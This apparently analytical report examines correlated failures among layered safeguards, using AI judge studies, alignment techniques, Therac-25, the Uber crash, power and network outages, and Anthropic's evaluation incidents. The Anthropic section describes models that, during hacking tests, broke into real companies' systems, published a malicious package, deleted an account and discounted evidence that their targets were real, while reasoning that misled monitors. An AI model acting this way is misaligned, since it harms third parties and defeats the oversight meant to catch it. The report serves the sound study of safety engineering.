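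The correlation between two models depends heavily on the task. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were the most correlated of Kohli's pairs, at 0.60. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and found that the two models' errors correlated at 0.74, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Yet *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks. They were the two best performers in that study, and a group of weaker models correlated at 0.90, contrary to the trend that Goel and colleagues found. The studies used different model versions and measures, and 62 tasks is a small sample. Still, a developer cannot assume that a correlation measured on one task holds for another.

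Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were also correlated, including when the language models came from each vendor's higher tier. The data could not show whether the cause was shared training, a shared habit of reading instructions literally or something else.

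### Safeguards on an agent's actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested five actual safeguards on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. One safeguard was a list of 174 rules, each matching a pattern in the text of the action. The other four were language models acting as judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

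Two of the judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. If they had failed independently, 1.1 per cent would have got past both, but 5.2 per cent did. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent. Combined with one of those judges, they missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if the two had failed independently.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

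n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. Two judges that miss 10.5 per cent each and 5.2 per cent together count as ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. On a strict count, any two judges counted as between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge as between 1.9 and 2.1. Adding a judge from DeepSeek, a third vendor, helped barely more than adding a second judge from the same vendor.

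The OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person instead of blocking them. If someone is there to stop those actions, the judge missed only 1.4 per cent of the total, which makes it the most accurate judge. The strict count assumes nobody is there and treats the referrals as misses, which raises the rate to 9.8 per cent and makes the judge's accuracy ordinary.

The result for the rules is less certain than the result for the judges. Yang found no correlation between the failures of rules and judges but could not establish that they fail independently, and there were few joint failures. More than four-fifths of the dangerous actions came from collections that the developers had used to tune or patch the rules. The rules missed 53 per cent of the remaining actions, which included cloud and database operations they did not target. The experiment also did not include anyone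 trying to get past the safeguards, as a real attacker would.

### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai considered the innermost layer, the techniques meant to make a model safe in itself, and left out monitoring and testing. They compared seven:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its output.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
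- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model under a less capable supervisor.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker models, and the combined result serves to train a stronger one.
- Representation engineering alters patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
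- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own.

For each technique, they asked whether any of seven conditions could make it fail.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of the technique | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; unclear for debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
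| The model learns early on to feign good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training for good behaviour generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

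The table follows Dung and Mai's chart, which their text contradicts in places. The text suggests that iterated amplification is also open to feigned behaviour and collusion, and that Scientist AI could fail at very high capabilities.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure conditions, so using all three together may add little protection. They are also the cheapest techniques, because they fit the standard method of training a model on a mass of text and then refining it with feedback. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails in unusual conditions over one that fails less often but in the same conditions as the rest. They recommend public money for Scientist AI, which companies have little commercial reason to build. They also recommend work on combining debate with representation engineering, since dangerous generalisation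 is the only condition in the table that affects both, and more research on generalisation.

Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it contains no experiment. Counting the conditions under which techniques fail treats all the conditions as equally likely and equally serious. Two techniques that could both fail when a model feigns good behaviour might fail on different models, in which case using both would still help. To test this, researchers could train many models with known hidden faults, apply the techniques separately and in pairs, and compare the joint failure rate with the product of the separate rates, as Yang did for rules and judges. Sudden jumps in capability would be much harder to reproduce in such an experiment.

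### Builder, defender and breaker

Ghanem applies the same concern to software security. One model now writes a program, another reviews and hardens it, and a third attacks it to find what the others missed. If all three belong to the same model family, the second may tend to overlook a flaw that the first tends to introduce, and the third may never test for it.

Standards for checking software do not prevent this. IEEE 1012, which covers independent verification, requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet all of these requirements and still license the same model. Ghanem proposes measuring independence directly, using the covariance formula that Littlewood and Miller derived for pairs of programs. The proposed measure is

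ρ = miss rate on the builder's own flaws / miss rate on flaws planted independently

A ρ of 1 means independence. If a reviewing model misses 20 per cent of planted flaws but 50 per cent of those the building model introduced, ρ is 2.5, so flaws escape 2.5 times as often as independence would predict. Ghanem recommends calculating ρ for each type of flaw, and again whenever either model changes. Users do not always know when a model has changed. Yang asked for one version of Claude and received another in 50 of 112 batches, usually with no sign of it except in the record of each call.

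Ghanem reports no experiment, and nobody has yet measured ρ across all three roles. The closest evidence covers only the building role. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometry error, drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contains them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems and also found far more joint failures than chance would produce.

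In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities. This is evidence that automated testers are good at finding flaws. But because the organisers planted the flaws, the result bears on the denominator of Ghanem's ratio and doesn't show how many of its own model family's flaws a tester would miss.

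Ghanem does not conclude that a person must approve everything. Conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs do not learn from the same data as a language model, so they can independently check for the kinds of flaw they cover. But they cannot decide whether the specification is right. Ghanem leaves that decision to people, along with responsibility for the outcome and the power to stop the system. Human reviewers can also lose their independence. Ghanem predicts that they will miss more of the flaws the machine missed if they see its verdict before forming their own.

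### What correlated layers still add

A second layer can be worth having even if it is far from independent of the first. Yang's two judges together missed half as many dangerous actions as either did alone. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, deciding by majority, and average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. This result somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because a single bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and two others could usually outvote it. Nogueira and colleagues found a smaller gain. Five programs voting together raised the share of problems solved without error from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the improvement that independence would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that figure fell below 30 per cent.

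Kohli's panel gained almost nothing, partly because it combined its judges by vote, which lets several weaker judges overrule a better one. By contrast, when safeguards act in sequence and any of them can block an action, an extra layer cannot let more harm through, however closely it resembles the others. But it causes more false alarms, because it can also block harmless actions.

Real diversity among safeguards takes more computing, roughly five times as much for five programs as for one. A safeguard of a different kind may also be much less capable outside the area its designers had in mind, as Yang's rules were with cloud operations. Improving that safeguard does not necessarily help the whole system. Adding cloud rules reduced the rules' own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that every judge in a group of three had missed. Even so, on the strict count, adding the original rules to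 three judges caught 17 to 28 more dangerous actions, depending on the judges, while adding a fourth judge caught 0 to 13 more.

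## When one safeguard is the reason for leaving out another

Designers sometimes remove or switch off a safeguard because they trust another one to do the job. If the trusted safeguard then fails, there is no backup. This differs from a common-cause failure, where both safeguards are in service. It is also easy to miss, because the decision looks sensible at the time and the organisation may still list both safeguards among its defences.

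### The probability that nothing is left

Suppose an AI developer tests models in environments that should have no internet connection, but 1 per cent of them have one by mistake. Suppose also that a monitor would miss 5 per cent of the harmful actions that follow. As with the backup pumps, the probability that both safeguards fail is

P(isolation fails) × P(monitor fails | isolation fails)

where the vertical bar means "given that". With the monitor running, this is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If the developer switches the monitor off because the environment is isolated, the second probability becomes 1 and the total rises to one in 100. The risk is now twenty times as high, although the isolation is as good as before.

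The developer can recover most of the lost protection by checking the isolation. If d is the probability that somebody notices the connection in time to switch the monitor on, the total becomes

0.01 × (d × 0.05 + (1 − d))

When d is 0.9, the total is 0.00145, or about one in 690. When nobody checks, d is 0 and the total is back to one in 100.

The 1 per cent is usually a guess. If isolation works almost perfectly when set up correctly, its reliability depends mostly on the chance that somebody set it up correctly. A mistake in the setup also exposes every test in that environment until somebody finds it.

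### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Its predecessor, the Therac-20, also had a computer, but independent circuits and mechanical interlocks stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe. In the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this work to software and left out some of the hardware safeguards. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

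At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to the code for electrons within a few seconds. The software registered only part of the correction, so the machine fired a beam of X-ray strength without the parts that should have been in its path. The patient was supposed to receive 180 rads and probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. Three weeks later the same thing happened to another patient there.

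After these accidents, a physicist in Chicago found the same software fault in a Therac-20. There it had blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers but injured no one, because the hardware cut off the beam. The two machines make an unusually clean comparison because they shared a fault, but only the Therac-20 had a safeguard independent of the software.

The comparison also shows why AECL trusted the software too much. AECL had reused code from earlier machines, where interlocks had hidden the code's errors, so years of safe operation made the code seem reliable. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. A safeguard's good record is weak evidence for removing a second safeguard that helped produce that record. AECL would have had a better estimate if it had counted how often the older machines'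 interlocks tripped and recorded why.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, though it could not reproduce the failure. It changed the design and told users that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. The Tyler accidents happened after that, and in 1987, under pressure from regulators, AECL finally added hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

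### The Uber test car

The Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 had three possible sources of emergency braking: the car's factory system, Uber's automated driving system and the safety driver. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, traced how Uber came to rely on the driver.

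Uber disabled the car's factory automatic braking whenever its own system was driving. It said that the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and that the car could not rank conflicting brake commands. Uber also restricted its own system's braking because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert.

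The system detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her. The driver, who had been looking at a phone, had no earlier warning and no time to react.

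Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and struck her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but even a much less effective system would have been better than none.

The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. People are poor at watching automation that rarely needs them, and Uber had cut the crew from two to one five months before the crash. Afterward, Uber left the factory braking on, removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car, so it evidently could have overcome the technical obstacles to keeping these safeguards earlier.

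### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In 2026 Anthropic found that several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

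Claude models normally run with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block misuse. Anthropic switched these off for the tests to measure what the models could do. This was a good reason, because when Anthropic later tried its current classifiers on three of the incidents, they blocked the exercises almost as soon as they had processed the instructions. The models kept their safety training. Anthropic wrote that running them this way "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

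Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Irregular's environments had a working internet connection. Neither company had checked every route to the internet, and nobody was watching these runs live. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but not which systems they could attack. The false assumption that the environments were offline weakened several safeguards. It justified switching off the classifiers, made live monitoring seem unnecessary, and gave the models a reason to treat real computers as simulated. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

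The table summarises the four known incidents, using Anthropic's fuller account of 9 September.

| Model | Trouble in the exercise | Action outside it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable | Took over an outside party's machine and read one person's data | The model used up its computing allowance |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model could not find the flag, and a real company shared the fictional one's name | Downloaded the real company's user records and, in at least one run, deleted an account | In the run examined most closely, the model lost access |
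| Mythos 5 | The model sought a way in through a public software library | Published a malicious package and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model identified a real company and stopped |

In at least two of the four, the exercise had become impossible before the model went elsewhere. When its target disappeared, the early Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but a configuration error had broken the command for ending the task. It tried seven more times. That command was the test's intended fallback, and it failed along with the isolation.

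### Months without discovery

These failures happened slowly enough for people to step in. Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm. Loose coupling of this kind leaves time to intervene, but it helps only if someone is watching the run.

Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a developer reviews one transcript in a hundred at random, the chance of including at least one of seven bad runs is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7 per cent. Reviewing one in ten raises the chance to about half, and the reviewer still has to recognise the problem.

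On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, halted its cybersecurity tests that day, and identified three incidents the next. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs searched, the earliest from April. Anthropic had reached only two of the three affected organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

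Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for an outside investigation. It contained the Opus 4.6 run from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This process found all four incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but the transcripts were also Claude's, and a Claude reviewer may overlook the same things as the model it is reviewing.

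Anthropic had spent much of the spring strengthening its security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. A test range full of fictional companies looks harmless, which is probably why it received less attention than systems holding customer data.

### The scanner that ran the package

The Mythos 5 incident spread by way of another organisation's defences. The model uploaded its package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and fifteen outside systems installed and ran it. In July Anthropic described one of them as a security company's malware scanner. By September it believed that all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to see what they do.

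One scanner leaked its access credentials while running the package, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. If Anthropic is right about the fifteen systems, no ordinary user ran the package, and the only known damage came through a system designed to catch such software. A scanner has to run suspicious code, so it should hold nothing worth stealing. In July Anthropic said it believed the scanner had treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. If so, the security company had trusted PyPI much as Anthropic had trusted Irregular's isolation.

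The public record broadly supports Anthropic's description. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), a journalist's newsletter, reports that the package appeared on 18 July, that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes and that a standard installation tool downloaded it 19 times that day. Nineteen downloads are compatible with fifteen systems, since one system can download a package more than once. Anthropic credits PyPI's own security systems with stopping the package, while *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), a story in the Austrian tabloid Heute, credits a man from Vienna who found it and warned of it. Both accounts could be true if his warning led to the quarantine.

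### Operational failure or model misbehaviour

Anthropic changed its explanation over six weeks. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) On 31 August it described a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. In September it focused on those faults, which it called biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way let the models continue) and recklessness (pursuing the task even where this could do harm).

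| | 30 July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Records searched | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Systems that ran the package | 15, including one security scanner | 15, all thought to be security scanners |
| Why the models attacked real systems | They took them for part of the exercise | They also discounted evidence and acted recklessly |
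| The research model's decision to stop | A possible sign of progress | Possibly luck |

Anthropic also corrected two details on 10 September, a day after publication. The package had been available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had entered one neighbouring system, not several. An earlier correction, on 3 August, changed only the name of the test in OpenAI's incident.

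The July explanation relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic later decided it should not have treated such statements as proof of what the model believed. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the surrounding context, and they judged 79 per cent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions.

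The researchers also restarted the model from points in the transcript after altering the evidence it saw. When they added stronger signs of a real system shortly before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns, with or without the stronger signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the computer was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. If a false belief had been the whole explanation, the stronger signs alone should have changed its behaviour more.

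Opus 4.7, by contrast, described the target in its reasoning as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which it acted against the company from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero. A clear statement of scope in the original instructions might therefore have prevented this incident, even with the connection open.

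The research model needed a working way to abandon an impossible task as well as better judgement. It was the one that stopped on its own, which Anthropic cited in July with cautious optimism about newer models. But when the researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. When they gave it a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

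The case for operational failure is still strong, because closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models were inclined to do. All four took place in one partner's environments, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lay in the evaluation supply chain, not in four independent model failures. This explains why the incidents clustered in one place, but not why Mythos 5 kept going despite hours of evidence that it had left the exercise. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic notes that the testers had connected the model deliberately, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain that incident.

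The classifiers were off and nobody was watching, so the model's own restraint was the last safeguard. The probability of harm was the probability that the isolation failed multiplied by the probability that the model went ahead once it had. Anthropic and Irregular were responsible for the isolation, and they also made the models more likely to go ahead by telling them that it was intact and, in one case, by leaving them no way to stop. Training was also partly responsible for how likely the models were to go ahead. Anthropic had made a version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. It released a version without them, partly because staff found that version easier to use and partly because it suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now says that leaving them out was a mistake.

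In simulations that recreated these conditions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the later Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The exact rates mean little, because the program running the simulations was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that called its surroundings fake was correct. But Mythos 5 did far worse than any other model in the comparison, so the conditions alone don't explain its behaviour.

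The September explanation is better supported than the July one, and it is more credible because it is less flattering to Anthropic. But Anthropic was investigating its own product. It used language models to classify much of the evidence, and it considers its attempts to read the models' internal states inconclusive.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to conduct an investigation with access to transcripts and staff. The initial term was eight weeks from early September, with an option to extend it. METR had published no findings from that investigation by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also from METR, addresses a different question. It is based only on Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto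 its publication, though the company made no redactions.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic could not have left its classifiers on, because they would have blocked the exercises. But it could have used monitors that ignore hacking inside the exercise and react only when a model reaches the internet or tries to escape, which would not have spoiled the measurements. Anthropic built such monitors within about a month of discovering the incidents. They block the action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic found that they reliably caught the behaviour in tests on the incident transcripts.

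Other monitors did less well. One that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. It could read the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. The false premise could therefore have made this monitor ineffective too, even if it had been running. In the research model's case, by contrast, the monitor flagged the run only because the model itself had noticed and described the harm. Showing the monitor each transcript both with and without the reasoning might catch more than either version alone.

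Anthropic also set rules for outside firms that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The firms should verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look elsewhere. Instructions should state what is in scope, and should tell the model not to use the internet rather than that there is none. That instruction still applies if the isolation fails, when a claim that there is no internet would be false and could mislead the model. The firms should monitor every run live and end any that goes out of bounds.

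Most of these rules raise d in the earlier formula, the probability that somebody notices a failure of isolation in time. Anthropic's review of its own recent tests shows why they are needed. It found further misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. The rules also allow some tests to have internet access on purpose, if Anthropic and the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its agreed scope. Such a test has no isolation to fall back on, so the live monitor has to work the first time.

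## Protective systems that spread a failure

Any protective device can fail by not acting when it should or by acting when it shouldn't. A monitor meant to halt dangerous AI tests, for example, can miss one or can halt a harmless test. Many protective devices work by disconnecting something, so a false alarm can cause an emergency in other parts of the system that depend on whatever was disconnected. Designers tend to worry more about missed emergencies, though, and to treat false alarms as an inconvenience.

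### Voting between channels

Engineers call the action of a protective device a *trip*. They often install several *channels*, each with its own sensor and logic, and require a set number of them to signal before a trip occurs. Let p be the probability that a channel fails to respond to a real emergency, and s the probability that it responds to a harmless disturbance.

Suppose each channel independently misses an emergency with probability p and trips falsely with probability s, where both are small. If either of two channels can trip the system, it misses an emergency only when both channels miss it, which has probability p². But a false trip by either channel trips the system, so the probability of a false trip is 1 − (1 − s)², or about 2s. If both channels must agree, the probability is about 2p for a missed emergency and s² for a false trip. If two of three channels must agree, the system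 misses an emergency when any two channels miss it. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is about 3p², and the probability of a false trip is likewise about 3s².

The table shows the results when p is 0.01 and s is 0.02.

| Rule | Misses a real emergency | Trips on a harmless disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| One of two must trip | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Both must trip | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
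| Two of three must trip | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |

Two-of-three voting misses fewer emergencies and causes fewer false trips than a single channel, which is why nuclear and chemical plants often pay for the third channel. With only two channels, the choice depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose a plant has 1,000 harmless disturbances for every real emergency. Letting either channel trip the plant, instead of requiring both, adds about 39 false trips per emergency and cuts the chance of missing that emergency by about 2 percentage points. This is worthwhile only if a missed emergency does more than about 2,000 times as much harm as a false trip.

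These formulas assume that the channels err independently. If a tenth of each channel's errors come from causes that affect all three, the beta-factor model gives two-of-three figures of about 0.0012 for missed emergencies and 0.003 for false trips, well above those in the table.

The arithmetic also leaves out the effect of a false trip on other devices. In an electricity grid, one device's trip can change the voltage that the next device measures and make that device more likely to trip too.

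### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened 49 experts from operators and regulators, who published their final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event the first of its kind because the cascade spread through excessive voltage.

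Voltage in a grid depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers it. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a power line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded.

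Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to keep their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Plants that were absorbing reactive power therefore absorbed less whenever their output fell, even if the voltage was already high. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a typical setting, a 500 megawatt (MW) fall in output would reduce absorption by about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power).

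In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage swung across the grid in two episodes. Operators steadied the grid by reconnecting lines and cutting exports to France, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, when the voltage dipped during the swings. They had to switch these coils by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

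| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, some small generators drop out, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
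| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage rose at nearby plants, bringing them closer to their own trip settings. The next large trip came 19 seconds later, and within three more seconds the two countries were losing synchronism with the European grid.

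The Granada device measured the voltage on the transformer's 220-kilovolt (kV) side. The voltage on the 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, below even the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses, so an operator watching only the main grid would have seen an acceptable voltage.

Such a trip may have protected the plant's equipment even though it was wrong for the grid, so whether it counts as an error depends on what the device is supposed to protect. The panel found that some plants had set their protection to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would let a brief spike pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain let its 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV at times and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

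Load shedding then raised the voltage further. It disconnects customers when the grid's frequency drops, so that demand falls to match the remaining generation. But the customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power, and the lines carried less current once demand fell. Both changes pushed the voltage up. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) also warns that load shedding can make excessive voltage worse. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review, but Bialek describes the same effect. The panel found that load shedding had worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. It probably did not decide the outcome, because Spain and Portugal were already losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid when it began.

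The panel could not explain every trip. Some owners had no fault recordings for their plants, according to a passage quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026). The causes of the Badajoz trips and most of the later ones were still unknown at the time of the panel's earlier factual report, according to a summary in Modern Power Systems. Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism in a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points. Their result supports the panel's explanation of the cascade but cannot show why a particular plant disconnected.

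Manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, so the panel's main remedies are automatic. It recommends that renewable plants adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, that shunt reactors switch automatically, and that Spain keep its grid between 380 and 420 kV. It also recommends that operators investigate every unexpected trip during normal operation. This could have helped in Spain, where excessive voltage had often disconnected generators and customers before April 2025, according to EPRI. Like the interlock trips on the older radiotherapy machines, these disconnections hurt nobody but were evidence of a dangerous fault.

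A plant's owner also has a reason to set its protection to disconnect early, since this protects the owner's equipment while everyone else bears most of the cost of a blackout. Penalties could change that. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that Spain's regulator, the CNMC, is preparing its first fines over the country's blackout, for minor infringements that carry a maximum of €600,000. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the CNMC opened only three cases for very serious infringements, including one against Iberdrola and one against Redeia, the grid operator's parent company.

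### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model relies on a file that lists its *features*, the traits of a request it uses for scoring. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

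At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database that supplied the file. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), the query that built the file then began to return duplicate entries, and the list grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The proxy, the software that carries customers' traffic, had a limit of 200 features, partly to stop any module from using too much memory, but its programmers had not provided for a file that exceeded the limit. The newer version of the proxy crashed instead of rejecting the file, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

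dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* lists ChatGPT, X and Spotify among the affected services. The fault was unrelated to the AI models behind ChatGPT. Outside measurements by ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, fit Cloudflare's account of the crash.

Errors reached customers by 11:28, and an automated test detected them at 11:31, but Cloudflare did not stop distributing the bad file until 14:24. At first only some of the database's machines had the new permissions, so the network sometimes received a good file and sometimes a bad one, and it kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down too. At 13:05 they reduced the damage by routing two internal services around the newer proxy. They then restored an older file,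 and most traffic was flowing by 14:30. All services had recovered by 17:06.

Cloudflare's products failed in different ways.

| Product | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Newer proxy | Crashed | Visitors got error pages |
| Older proxy | Gave every request a bot score of zero | Customers who blocked bots also blocked people; customers who did not use the score noticed nothing |
| Access, which checks logins to customers' applications | Rejected most new logins | Nobody got in unchecked, and people already logged in could continue |
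| Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human | Did not load | Most customers could not log in to change their Cloudflare settings |
| Email Security | Lost one source of information about senders | Mail kept flowing, with less accurate spam detection |

Failing closed was right for Access, because letting strangers into a company's applications could have done more damage than locking staff out for two hours. The bot detector should have failed open, since most websites can tolerate some extra bots for an afternoon. The older proxy kept running, but it gave every visitor a default score that had the same effect as labelling them a bot.

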